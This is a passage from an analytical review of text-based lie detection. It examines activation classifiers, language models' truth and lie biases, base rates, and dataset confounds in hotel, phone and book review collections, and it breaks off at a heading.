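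The activation classifier scored 87.4% on pairs and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.2%, a gap too large to be luck. But the two differed in more than whether they used activations, because the classifier had been trained on more than a hundred labelled statements of exactly the kind it was judging. Counting words with the same training also beat GPT-5.6 Sol, by 12 pairs, although a difference of that size could be chance. Much of the activation classifier's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore come from the labelled data. It also beat word counts by 11 points on pairs, which is better evidence that the activations add something.

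These results also test the signal-detection formulas. Given the classifier's 74.8% accuracy on single statements, the formulas predict 83% on pairs. The classifier reached 87.4%. The difference is only about seven pairs, but some excess makes sense because both statements in a pair come from the same speaker, so habits such as chattiness or bluntness largely cancel out. If GPT-5.6 Sol benefited in the same way, its accuracy on single statements would be closer to 62% than 64%.

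The classifier judged 74 of 80 pairs from women correctly and 65 of 79 from men, and 73 of 79 pairs from White speakers and 66 of 80 from Black speakers. Neither difference is statistically significant. When it judged statements singly, it misclassified about a quarter of the truthful ones as lies, at similar rates in all four groups. A sample of this size could easily fail to show a real bias.

### Comparing speakers with themselves

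The 94.3% in the last column comes from giving the program more information about the speaker. Suppose it has to find the lie in a pair of positive statements. It also receives the same speaker's two negative statements, with labels saying which is true. It subtracts the activations of the negative truth from those of the negative lie, which gives a direction, u, describing how this speaker's lie differed from their truth. For the two positive statements, A and B, it calculates the difference v = A − B and measures how far v points along u:

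projection = (v · u) / ‖u‖

A second regression combines this number with the original classifier's preference between A and B. It judged 149 of 158 pairs correctly (94.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 89.5% to 97.4%).

Philosophy bear calls this figure provisional because the program might be recognising which acquaintance a statement is about. If a negative statement about Bob is labelled a lie, the speaker likes Bob, so a positive statement about Bob must be true. A program that could tell which positive statement was about Bob would always label it correctly, without learning anything about how people lie.

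To test this, Philosophy bear checked whether the activations could be used to match each speaker's four statements by acquaintance. Four statements can be divided into two pairs in three ways, so guessing would succeed for about 26 of 79 speakers. The matching succeeded for 21. This is only partly reassuring, because one of the two wrong divisions pairs the positive statements together and the negative ones together. If statements in the same tone have similar activations, the matching will often choose that division, and it could score below a third even if the activations contain some information about who is being described. A better test would offer only the two divisions that match each positive statement with a negative one, where guessing would give 50%.

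### Lies or hidden feelings

Philosophy bear thinks the classifier detects whether speakers really like the person they are talking about, rather than lying as such. On this account, a trace of dislike means that a positive statement is a lie and a negative one is true.

The two explanations make different predictions about a classifier trained on positive statements and tested on negative ones. If lying itself left a trace, perhaps because inventing things takes effort, the classifier should still do better than chance. If it had learned to associate warmth with honesty, it should tend to get the negative statements wrong, because the liar is the warmer speaker in those. In Philosophy bear's test, accuracy fell below chance. There was a similar reversal in the regression that used the speaker's other pair, where the projection had a negative weight. But recognising the acquaintance would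 also produce a negative weight, so the test across different speakers is the stronger evidence.

Some independent evidence suggests that real liking shows, at least on video. Without mentioning lies, ten Brinke and colleagues showed 290 students the White speakers' positive statements and asked them to rate each speaker. The students found speakers slightly more attractive when they were telling the truth (3.89 versus 3.78 on a seven-point scale), and the difference was linked to how warm the speakers seemed. An effect this small is compatible with observers doing barely better than chance when asked directly who is lying.

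The hidden-feelings explanation is probably incomplete. If the classifier had found one general signal of liking, reversing its answers should work well on the other kind of statement. But Philosophy bear describes the two patterns as unrelated or only slightly opposed, so dislike hidden in a compliment and affection hidden in a complaint may show up in the text in mostly different ways.

The classifier may also have learned which kinds of people speakers chose to describe. Positive statements are true when they are about a liked person and false when they are about a disliked person, and the reverse holds for negative statements. If speakers tended to choose siblings and best friends as people they liked, and former friends or co-workers as people they disliked, then words like "sister" would indicate truth in positive statements and lies in negative ones. This would produce the same reversal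 even if speakers' feelings did not affect their wording. It would also help explain why word counts did so well. Researchers could test this by removing words for relationships from the transcripts, or by asking speakers to choose a liked and a disliked person of the same kind, such as two colleagues.

Whichever of these explanations is right, the high scores are weak evidence of how well the method detects lies that don't involve a hidden attitude. Someone who invents an alibi or denies taking money isn't necessarily hiding a like or dislike of anyone. The method seems more likely to work on false praise, or on an employee's false claim to get on with a manager, but that would need to be tested on new labelled statements.

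Using the method on a real person would also require other statements by that person. Philosophy bear argues that investigators could often collect these, or get the person to produce them, and presents the test on pairs as a stand-in for having them. But investigators who compare a new statement with one known to be true can't assume that the new one is a lie, whereas in the forced choice exactly one of the two statements always is.

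MU3D is probably unusually easy for a trained classifier because its statements barely vary in topic. When Philosophy bear used word frequencies to detect lies in a dataset by Loconte and Kleinberg, in which people embedded lies in longer accounts, accuracy on single statements was 55%, compared with 67.3% on MU3D.

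## Interviews with people accused of cheating

Unlike the speakers in MU3D, the people in Timothy Levine's cheating interviews chose whether to lie and had something to lose. In *NSF Truth and Lie Video Collection*, Levine describes how a student plays a trivia game for a cash prize with a partner who secretly works for the researchers. The student gets an opportunity to cheat, and an interviewer then asks what happened. Students who cheat risk losing money and getting into trouble with their university.

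*Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) describes a version with 33 students. When the experimenter left the room, four of the students looked at the answer sheet. An interviewer who trained police and soldiers in interrogation then questioned each student for about four minutes, asking how they had known the answers they got right, how somebody might cheat, and what their partner would say when interviewed.

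Labels from these interviews are more reliable than courtroom verdicts because the experimenters know for certain whether a student cheated. Each label also applies to one claim, such as "I didn't cheat", which is a lie if the student looked at the answers. Honest and lying students face the same accusation, unlike the witnesses and defendants in the trial clips, so a denial alone doesn't identify the liars.

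The design also has drawbacks. Students choose whether to cheat, so those who do may differ from the others in personality or manner of speaking, and a judge could respond to those differences instead of the lie. Lies are also scarce. Only 18 of the 112 denials that Markowitz and Levine used in 2026 were false.

### Gemini's verdicts on recordings

Before that, *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reported 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. The studies varied the topic, how long people talked, what share of them were lying, and which persona the model adopted. They also varied the medium, but only between video with sound and sound alone. The announcement from Markowitz's university, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), mentions no study that used written text, so the results are only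 indirect evidence about lies in text.

Gemini was most accurate on people's statements about their feelings toward friends, at 57.7%, and it judged 71.7% of those statements true. In the cheating interviews, it judged more than three quarters of the interviewees to be lying. Higley reports that in one study the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths.

Most of this swing reflects a change in Gemini's bias rather than in its ability to tell lies from true statements. The following figures assume that half of the statements were lies in both cases. Gemini accepted about 79% of true statements about friends and caught 36% of the false ones. Under the signal-detection model used above for MU3D, a judge with the same ability and no bias would be right about 59% of the time on friends and 54% on cheating, which is a modest difference. The share of statements that Gemini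 judged true changed much more, from 72% on friends to about 17% on cheating.

Changing the persona didn't help. Markowitz and Levine tried personas such as an FBI agent and an undergraduate, and say in their later paper that this made no meaningful difference to accuracy or bias. Cohen, in *Can AI detect when a person is lying*, a news report on the study, agrees that accuracy hardly changed but says the personas did shift the bias. There was little reason to expect more, because a persona gives the model no new information about the speaker. It also doesn't create a new judge, since the study's 19,000 "AI participants" were all the same model.

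### The cost of suspicion when most people are honest

Gemini's accuracy fell to 15.9% when Markowitz and Levine tested it on interviews with a realistic share of liars. People judge these interviews correctly more than 70% of the time. The base-rate formula shows how accuracy can fall so far below chance. The table applies the rates Higley reports to 1,000 imaginary interviewees.

| | 500 honest, 500 lying | 900 honest, 100 lying |
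|---|---|---|
| Honest people believed | 98 | 176 |
| Honest people called liars | 402 | 724 |
| Liars caught | 429 | 86 |
| Liars believed | 71 | 14 |
| Accuracy | 53% | 26% |
| Share of accusations that are right | 52% | 11% |

The trusting judge in the earlier example went from 55% to 83% when lies became rare. This suspicious one goes from 53% to 26%, again with no change in skill. In general, when the share of lies falls, accuracy changes by

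change in accuracy = (fall in share of lies) × (accuracy on truths − accuracy on lies)

Here that is 0.4 × (19.5 − 85.8), or a loss of 26.5 points.

The reported 15.9% is even lower. Overall accuracy falls between accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies, so if Gemini still detected more than 16% of the liars, it must have classified fewer than 16% of the honest interviewees as truthful. If a tenth of the interviewees were lying and Gemini still detected 85.8% of them, it classified only about 8% of the honest ones as truthful.

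The same arithmetic could explain the 42.7% accuracy that Cohen reports on interviews that lasted a little over two minutes. With the rates in the table, Gemini would get that score if about a third of the people lied. A score below 50% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini mistook signs of lying for signs of honesty.

The human accuracy figures should be interpreted with similar caution. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), an expert interviewer judged all 33 students correctly, and 136 other students who watched the tapes were right 79.1% of the time. But only four of the 33 had cheated, so answering "didn't cheat" for every student would have been correct about 88% of the time.

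Jarrett describes a more convincing follow-up, in which five federal agents interviewed 89 students. In 40 cases, the student or the partner had cheated. Students who watched the clips were right 93.6% of the time, compared with the 55% they would have scored by always answering "no cheating". However, the agents obtained confessions in 34 of the 40 cases, and if viewers saw those confessions, they had no lie left to detect. The interviewers' skill lay largely in asking questions that drew out the truth, which a model judging a finished recording or transcript cannot do.

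### Cheating interviews as text

The 2026 study by Markowitz and Levine used transcripts, so it directly tests lie detection in text. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged two sets of cheating interviews without being given labelled examples. One set has 112 transcripts of the students' side alone, 94 honest and 18 deceptive. The other has 67 transcripts that include the interviewer's questions, 62 honest and 5 deceptive. Each prompt contained one of seven psychological theories of deception, so none was neutral.

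On the students' answers alone, accuracy ranged from 32% to 74% depending on the prompt. Almost all of this variation came from how often the models judged answers truthful. Prompts that made them do so more often gave higher accuracy because 84% of the students were honest, but even the best prompt did worse than believing everyone. The average of accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies, which doesn't depend on the share of honest students, was between 46% and 51% under every prompt, so the models couldn't distinguish false denials from true ones.

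One would expect an average close to 50% if the answers contained no useful cues. Levine (2021) argues in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that cues are generally uninformative, not reversed, so a judge who relies on them should do no better than chance, but not much worse.

When the transcripts included the questions, the same average rose to between 56% and 64%. Perhaps good questions produced more revealing answers. But there were only five liars, so classifying one of them differently can change accuracy on lies by 20 points.

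The same four models judged all of the study's materials with the same prompts, so the results can also be compared between materials. The table averages results across the seven prompts and leaves out runs in which the models also received passages from the psychology literature.

| Material | Share actually true | Average share judged true | Range across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating interviews, answers only | 84% | 40% | 24–84% |
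| Cheating interviews with questions | 93% | 47% | 30–70% |
| Courtroom clips | 50% | 48% | 30–81% |
| Statements about acquaintances | 50% | 62% | 18–91% |
| Hotel reviews | 50% | 79% | 50–98% |

The models were most likely to judge material deceptive where it contained the fewest lies. Gemini's tendency to judge the cheating interviews deceptive therefore can't be explained only by the peculiarities of one small model or by a reaction to nervous faces and voices.

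### The accusation or the answers

One explanation is that a language model is more likely to judge someone guilty when the text shows that they have been accused. Another is that it responds to how the answers are worded. Denials may be short and defensive and contain few details, all of which people commonly take as signs of lying.

Removing the interviewer's questions from the transcripts doesn't hide the accusation, because an answer such as "I didn't cheat" still reveals it. The models doubted the students even without the questions, but the setting, and not only the wording, could explain this.

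The average share judged true was slightly higher with the questions (47%) than without them (40%). Adding the questions should have lowered it if accusatory questions were the problem. The difference is weak evidence against the setting as the cause, since the two sets contain different students and interviews.

Under five of the seven prompts, the models classified cheating denials as true less often than statements about acquaintances. The two exceptions were the prompts with instructions to look for details, or for details that somebody could check. If the cause was that the denials lacked detail, those two prompts should have widened the gap. Instead, the models classified 52% of denials and 41% of statements about acquaintances as true under one, and 24% and 18% under the other. A lack of detail therefore probably doesn't explain why denials were classified as true less often under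 the other five prompts, although some other feature of the wording could.

Gemini's results also give some support to the idea that the setting affects the verdict. Markowitz and Levine varied the background information that came with the recordings. According to Cohen, this made the model more suspicious in some cases and more trusting in others, but rarely more accurate.

The setting seems the better explanation overall, partly because honest students and cheats will both deny cheating, so the words alone give a judge little evidence. The verdict then depends on a guess about how often accused people are guilty. About one in six of the 112 students had cheated, but under most prompts the models answered as if more than half had. A direct test would show a model the same answers twice, once as part of an investigation into cheating and once as part of a routine conversation after a quiz,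 with any mention of cheating removed from both.

### Whether models have become less trusting

Earlier language models had almost the opposite problem, because they were biased toward judging messages true. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) compared people with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. People judged 59% to 64% of messages true, depending on the prompt, while the models judged 67% to 99% true. People also had little skill at detecting lies, and were right only 50% to 53% of the time.

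In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) report the older models' combined results for each prompt. When asked neutrally whether the writer was lying, the models judged 99.4% of messages true and caught about 1% of the lies. Warning them that the text might be deceptive barely helped, and they still judged 97.2% true. When told that half of the messages were lies, they judged 66.7% true and caught 45% of the lies.

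Barkett and colleagues gave newer models the same three prompts, using 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. They tested whether reasoning models, which are trained to work through intermediate steps before answering, are less likely to judge a review true. They compared a reasoning and a non-reasoning model from each of three companies. The table shows the share of reviews that each model judged true, averaged over the three prompts.

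| Company | Reasoning model | Judged true | Non-reasoning model | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 54.5% | GPT-4.1 | 90.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.8% | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 78.7% | V3 | 55.3% |
| Average | | 59.3% | | 71.0% |

The difference between the averages comes from the OpenAI pair of models. Without them, the reasoning models average 61.8% and the others 61.1%. DeepSeek's reasoning model judged text to be truthful much more often than its ordinary one did. Another OpenAI reasoning model, o4-mini, which the averages exclude, detected only 7% of the fake reviews when given a neutral prompt. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the gap as inconsistent across models.

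A model with less truth bias isn't necessarily better at detecting lies. DeepSeek V3 judged close to half of the reviews true under every prompt, but its accuracy was between 50.5% and 54%. o3 also had little bias, but it reached 74.5% accuracy with the prompt that mentioned deception.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 66.5% of the reviews true when asked neutrally, but only 29% of the same reviews when the question mentioned that the text might be deceptive. This warning made the model lie-biased, whereas such warnings had little effect on the models of 2023.

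Barkett and colleagues interpret the failure to catch lies as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. *Agentic Scaffolding* distinguishes the two, which is useful because a model that accepts a stranger's hotel review isn't agreeing with the user, who hasn't expressed an opinion about it.

Truth bias has clearly shrunk since the models of 2023, but not steadily with each new model. In the 2026 tests by Markowitz and Levine, the four models judged 59.7% of all statements true without the extra passages, close to the 57% that Bond and DePaulo found for people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged statements true more often than the older GPT-4o did. It was also the most accurate of the four, but about 59% of the 700 statements were true, which gave a small advantage to a model that tended to judge statements true.

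## Fake hotel and product reviews

Trained models score higher on reviews than on most other material. The best-known collection, OpSpam, holds 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half of them real and half fake. Ott, Choi and colleagues collected the positive fakes for *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011). They paid 400 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, a dollar each to write one. Each worker saw a hotel's name and website and had to imagine working in its marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic, positive customer review. The job took about eight minutes on average.

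The 400 real positive reviews came from TripAdvisor. Ott and colleagues couldn't check that these were honest, so they used the 20 hotels with the most reviews, where one more fake would make little difference, and left out reviews by first-time authors. They also matched the real reviews to the fakes in length, so that length couldn't be used to tell them apart. In *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam*, Ott, Cardie and Hancock later collected negative reviews in a similar way, to represent attacks on competitors.

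People find these fakes hard to spot. Three students judged 160 of the positive reviews, with accuracies of 53%, 57% and 62%. All three tended to believe what they read, and one called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake. A simple program classified nearly 90% of the reviews correctly after training on how often words and short phrases appeared and on counts of word categories that psychologists use.

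The table shows the accuracy that Miah and colleagues found on all 1,600 reviews.

| Model | No examples | Random examples | Similar examples, balanced | Similar examples, any label | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.5% | 68.4% | 71.9% | 74.5% | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49.3% | 57.7% | 60.1% | 64.8% | 90.3% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 59.6% | 58.0% | 62.9% | 92.3% |
| RoBERTa | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 88.1% |

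Fine-tuned LLaMA misjudged 124 reviews, while GPT-4o misjudged 408 even with its best examples. In July 2026, Samaradiwakara and colleagues reported a similar gap with models of the same generation. In their tests, GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 59.6% without examples to 72.1% with four similar examples, but DeBERTa, a relative of RoBERTa, reached 92.5% after fine-tuning.

GPT-4o's low score without examples is partly due to a bias toward one answer. Its accuracy of 58.5% and F1 of 53.7% imply that it classified roughly 91% of one class correctly and 26% of the other. It probably accepted nearly all the real reviews and most of the fakes as real, since language models usually judge hotel reviews to be true. Under the signal-detection model used for MU3D, a judge with the same ability and no bias would be correct about 64% of the time.

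The prompt may also have lowered the scores. Miah and colleagues print two prompts for verdicts, and both tell the model to evaluate transcripts from courtroom trials or interviews. If they used these unchanged for hotel reviews, the instructions were misleading. In the tests by Barkett and colleagues, which used a different prompt, o3 without examples did as well on hotel reviews as GPT-4o did with its best examples.

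### Learning the source instead of the lie

Paid workers wrote all the fake reviews in OpSpam, while the real ones come from travel sites. The two groups had different reasons for writing and different information in front of them. Ott and colleagues print one fake review that begins, "My husband and I stayed at the James Chicago Hotel for our anniversary." The real review beside it uses only "The James". A worker who has just read the full name on the task page may be more likely to copy it. If many workers did so, the full name would be a sign of a fake review, even though it has nothing to do with lying.

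A fine-tuned model would learn to use such a sign, because training rewards it for using whatever separates the two labels. The labels don't show whether a difference in wording comes from dishonesty or from Mechanical Turk. Testing the model on unseen reviews doesn't expose the problem, since they come from the same two sources and the shortcut works on them too. The shortcut would fail on a website where both honest customers and paid liars post. Because of this data-origin confound, a model that mostly recognises sources can look like a good lie detector.

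Some of the wording that marks fake reviews in OpSpam seems peculiar to that dataset. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) compared several English collections and found that hedges (words like "perhaps") and boosters (words like "certainly") strongly distinguished truthful from deceptive texts only in OpSpam. Frequent use of "I" and "me" pointed to deception there, but first-person pronouns mostly pointed to truth in the other collections. The study suggests that these features could be typical of online reviews in general or reflect how Mechanical Turk workers make things up on request.

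Choosing a prompt's examples by similarity can also introduce the confound. When Miah and colleagues retrieved the ten OpSpam reviews most similar to a fake one, regardless of label, about seven on average were also fake. On the trial clips and MU3D, about five of the ten examples had the same label as the item being judged. A model could therefore catch many of OpSpam's fakes by ignoring the review and choosing the more common label among its examples. Using equal numbers of real and fake examples removes this clue, and doing so lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.6 points and that of Gemma and LLaMA by nearly 5 points each.

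The fakes may resemble each other because they share a source. They may also be similar because people who have never stayed at a hotel have little to write about beyond its website and what hotels are generally like. Similarity of the second kind would result from fabrication itself, so it might help to detect fakes from other sources. The two explanations can't be tested separately with OpSpam, because no worker wrote an honest review and no fake came from a travel site.

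### Phone reviews from a single source

Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, ran an experiment to separate the effects of lying, owning the product and where the review came from. They recruited smartphone users on Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Owners reviewed the phones they liked most and least, either honestly or by claiming the opposite of what they thought. Other participants made up reviews of phones from brands they had never owned, and could look the phones up online first. The researchers also collected Amazon reviews with a "verified purchase" label and treated them as honest.

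They then trained a classifier on word frequencies and other simple features to tell honest reviews from fakes. In the first row of the table, the two classes differ only in honesty. In the other rows, they also differ in whether the writer owned the phone, where the review came from, or both.

| Difference between honest and fake reviews | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty only | 60.3% | 69.9% |
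| Honesty and ownership | 66.2% | 74.2% |
| Honesty and source | 86.9% | 84.4% |
| Honesty, ownership and source | 88.1% | 87–88% |

Accuracy rose by 27 points for positive reviews and 15 for negative ones when the reviews being compared also came from different sources. A difference in product ownership added only 4 to 6 points, so a lack of first-hand experience seems to matter much less than the source. The classifier could tell honest Amazon reviews from Prolific reviews about as well when the Prolific reviews were honest as when they were lies.

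Soldner and colleagues suggest that some of the Amazon reviews may have been fake, which would make them harder to distinguish from the Prolific lies. Sellers can get around the "verified purchase" label, for example by giving away products in return for praise. More than a thousand Amazon reviews were also about a different phone from the Prolific reviews they replaced or matched, so differences in topic may explain some of the apparent effect of source.

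Miah and colleagues used the phone reviews from Prolific as a control for OpSpam. The writers of both the truthful and the false reviews owned the phones and were recruited through that website. The table shows accuracy on these reviews and, for comparison, the gain from examples on OpSpam.

| Model | No examples | With examples | Gain | Gain on OpSpam | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 64.4% | 0 points | 16 points | not tested |
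| Gemma 2 9B | 57.3% | 62.4% | 5 points | 16 points | 73.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 59.8% | 64.3% | 5 points | 11 points | 73.4% |
| RoBERTa | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 73.2% |

Fine-tuned LLaMA was 19 points less accurate on the phone reviews than on OpSpam, and the other fine-tuned models dropped by 15 to 17 points. Phones and hotels are different subjects, so the confound may not account for the whole drop. But it could plausibly cause a drop this large, given how much the source of the reviews mattered in the experiment by Soldner and colleagues.

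Even 73% may overstate how well the models detect lies, because the honest praise was for people's favourite phones and the false praise was for their least favourite ones. If more people liked their iPhones than disliked them, the word "iPhone" would indicate honest praise whatever else the writer said. It was one of the strongest signs of honesty in the positive reviews, though Soldner and colleagues think this is because honest writers tend to emphasise the brand. A language model could use the brand name as a shortcut without being given any examples, since its training data includes plenty of text about which phones people like. Removing brand and model names from the reviews would show how much this shortcut affects accuracy.

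### Whether prompted models use the shortcut

Miah and colleagues argue that models given no examples don't use the confound in OpSpam, because a single review doesn't reveal how the sources differ. This is probably right for the models they tested. Gemma and LLaMA scored close to chance without examples, which would be unlikely if they recognised the sources. It is less certain for newer models, because OpSpam has been available since 2011 and may be in their training data.

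The paper is less consistent about prompts with examples. It says that ten carefully chosen examples may be enough for a model to start picking up patterns specific to the dataset. But it then concludes from the phone reviews that prompted models can't learn such patterns very well from a few examples, because they perform similarly on both collections. Gemma and LLaMA did perform similarly, scoring between 62% and 65% on both when given examples, but GPT-4o scored 74.5% on the hotel reviews and only 64.4% on the phone reviews.

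All three models also gained more from examples on the hotel reviews than on the phone reviews. The difference is clearest for GPT-4o. Without examples, its accuracy on hotels would have been about 64% if it had had no bias, the same as its actual accuracy on phones, where it had almost none. Similar examples made it better at telling real hotel reviews from fake ones, raising its unbiased accuracy to about 77%, but its accuracy at telling honest phone reviews from dishonest ones stayed at 64%.

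Miah and colleagues point out that examples also help on other datasets. Random examples raised LLaMA's F1 by 17 points on the trial clips, compared with 7 on OpSpam. The larger gain on the trial clips doesn't show that the gain on OpSpam came from detecting lies, because the trial clips have a similar problem with defendants and witnesses.

The difference between hotels and phones may have other causes. For example, the people who faked hotel reviews had probably never stayed at the hotels, whereas the lying phone owners had used the phones, so the examples may have shown GPT-4o what a review without first-hand experience looks like. A better test would use only phone reviews. Researchers could measure how much GPT-4o improves when given examples of honest Amazon reviews and Prolific lies, and compare that with how much it improves when both kinds come from Prolific. The reviews for this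 test are already public.

### Book reviews about different books

DeRev, a collection of Amazon book reviews, gives stronger evidence that a prompted model can use a shortcut. Its fake reviews were posted on Amazon and exposed by journalists, rather than written for a study. The honest reviews are of other books, by writers such as Arthur Conan Doyle and Stephen King, because the researchers assumed that nobody would bother to fake reviews of these books. A model can therefore often label a review correctly by identifying the book.

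Three of the six fine-tuned models that Samaradiwakara and colleagues tested on DeRev scored 100%, and two others scored 96%. The researchers attribute these scores to words that appear only in the fake reviews or only in the honest ones, a problem that *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* had already reported along with perfect scores. "Thriller" appears only in the fake reviews and "Stephen" only in the honest ones. A model can use these two words to classify some of the reviews without any evidence about whether the writer was lying.

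The version they used has 236 reviews. The reported scores show that 25 of them were in the test set, so a score of 96% means one mistake. Evidence for the test set's size includes two models' scores of 31.14% and 35.58%, which are the weighted F1 scores for giving all 25 reviews the same label when that label is correct for 12 or 13 of them, respectively.

GPT-4o classified 14 of the 25 reviews correctly without examples. It got 22 right when given the four most similar examples, and 23 when given four examples that were more varied. No other model improved as much. GPT-4o's F1 without examples was 55.9%, which is possible only if its 14 correct answers were split almost evenly between honest and fake reviews, so the improvement didn't come from correcting a bias toward one class. Choosing the most common label among the examples can't explain it either, because each set of four had two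 honest reviews and two fake ones.

GPT-4o most likely matched the subjects of the reviews to those of the examples in its prompt. If the prompt labels a review of a Stephen King book truthful, a model can guess that another review of a Stephen King book is truthful too. GPT-4o could instead have learned something about dishonesty in book reviews from four examples, but it would have had to learn far more from them than it did from the hotel examples. Checking this would require honest and fake reviews of the same books.

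### Reviews on real websites

Researchers who study reviews from a working website rarely know which ones are fake, so many count the reviews hidden by the site's filter as fake and the rest as real. Soldner and colleagues object that a model trained on these labels learns to imitate the filter, and that its measured accuracy is weak evidence of how well it detects lies. A word-based method that Mukherjee and colleagues applied to Yelp reviews was right 68% of the time, compared with 88% to 89% for similar methods on OpSpam. Some of the drop may come from errors by Yelp's filter, but all of the Yelp reviews also came from one site, so the method could not tell fake from real by recognizing which site a review came from.

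Fakes that people write for a study may also differ from those that companies buy. Soldner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which crowd workers wrote fake reviews of books from DeRev, and these differed from the fakes that had appeared on Amazon. A model trained on OpSpam might therefore miss many fakes on real review sites, even if it had learned something about made-up reviews.

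Fakes are especially hard to detect when the writer knows the product. Soldner and colleagues describe another study, in which Mechanical Turk workers reviewed electronic products or hotels. A classifier had some success at telling honest reviews from fakes when the fakes were about products the writers didn't know, but it did no better than chance when the writers lied about products they did know.

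*Evaluating LLMs on Deceptive Text Across Cultures* (Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis, 2025) tested language models on a collection of reviews that mixes these two kinds of fake. The models had between about 4 and 14 billion parameters, such as Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 3.1 8B, and some were fine-tuned on texts from ten English datasets. About 70% of the reviews are fake, so calling every review fake would be about 70% accurate, and no model did better than that. The fine-tuning data may have contributed, since about 72% of its texts were truthful.

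The fine-tuned models did better on other datasets, including hotel and restaurant reviews in English and product reviews in Dutch, where they beat prompted models. Adding one honest and one deceptive example to the prompt made little difference. This doesn't conflict with GPT-4o's gains from several similar examples, because these pairs were chosen at random.

Even a detector whose accuracy didn't depend on confounds would wrongly flag many reviews on a website where most are honest. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites a UK government study that found at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites were probably fake. Suppose a detector is right about 73.4% of both real and fake reviews, which was fine-tuned LLaMA's accuracy on phone reviews. Out of 1,000 reviews with 100 fakes, it would catch 73 fakes and wrongly flag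 239 honest reviews, so fewer than a quarter of the reviews it flagged would be fake.

### Reviews written by a language model

Language models can write fake reviews in seconds, so companies no longer need to pay people to write them. Meng and colleagues tested whether people and models could recognise these fakes, using 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and 25 that OpenAI's o1 wrote from product information. The researchers first studied how customers write, then told o1 to imitate them by varying the length, using some slang and making about five mistakes in every ten reviews.

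The judges were 288 people in the UK and seven language models that ranked among the best in March 2025. People saw each review once, and each model judged it three times.

| Judge | Accuracy | Real reviews judged real | AI reviews judged fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.8% | 65.8% | 35.8% |
| o1 | 50.0% | 100% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 89.3% | 9.3% |
| Grok-3 | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 48.0% | 84.0% | 9.3% |
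| Qwen2.5-Max | 48.0% | 86.7% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.0% | 38.7% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.6% | 80.0% | 6.7% |

No judge did better than guessing. Six of the seven models made nearly all their mistakes by accepting AI-written reviews as human. Grok-3 called every review real, and o1, which had written the fakes, recognised one only once in 75 attempts. On average, the models caught 9% of the fakes. People were more suspicious but still accepted most of them.

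Gemma's reported accuracy doesn't match its rates for real and AI-written reviews, which average 43%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The smaller mismatches in other rows may come from different ways of combining the three attempts. With only 50 reviews, guessing would usually score between about 36% and 64%, so even DeepSeek-R1's 38% could be due to chance.

Review length may explain the scores below 50%. The models tended to judge longer reviews as real, and the AI-written reviews averaged 66 words, compared with 36 for the real ones. People relied more on the star rating and were more likely to call a review fake if the rating was high. This helped them catch fake positive reviews but also made them doubt real ones.

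These results are about authorship rather than lying, because the instructions defined "real" as written by a human and "fake" as generated by AI. Under that definition, a review handwritten by a paid liar counts as real, while a customer's honest opinion written up by a chatbot counts as fake. Whether an AI-written review is deceptive depends on what the person who posts it believes.

The usual cues to deception don't apply to machine-written reviews either. Reality monitoring and cognitive load theory describe what lying demands of a person, but a language model that writes a kettle review has no memory of using the kettle, whether or not the person who posts the review has used it. GPT-4o's 50% in this study therefore doesn't contradict its higher scores on fakes that people wrote.

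Training may work better for detecting AI-written reviews. Papantoniou and colleagues describe a collection of 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-written hotel reviews in ten languages, on which fine-tuned models did well. Learning to recognise a review's source is appropriate here, because the source is what the researchers want to detect. But Meng and colleagues cite evidence that detectors can fail when the model that wrote the fakes is unknown. A website that removed every AI-written review would also remove those of honest customers who used AI to help with the writing.

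## Arguments against one's own beliefs, in several languages

For DeFaBel, Velutharambath and colleagues paid people in Germany and the UK to write short persuasive arguments about factual claims, such as whether camels store fat or water in their humps. An argument counts as deceptive if it contradicts what its writer believes, whether or not that belief is correct. The honest and deceptive texts come from the same kind of people doing the same task, so a model can't tell them apart by their source, as it can in some of the review collections.

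This makes DeFaBel a purer test of lying than most datasets. Unlike a defendant and a witness, an honest writer and a deceptive one can argue for the same claim, using the same facts and for the same pay. Checking the facts isn't enough to identify the deceptive writer, because people can sincerely argue for something false or argue for something true that they don't believe.

The design works only if people disagree about the claims. The researchers took 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, asked 161 people what they believed, and kept the 30 questions that divided them most. People's beliefs may still not split evenly on each claim, so a model that knew the facts might have a small advantage.

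### Writers who change their minds

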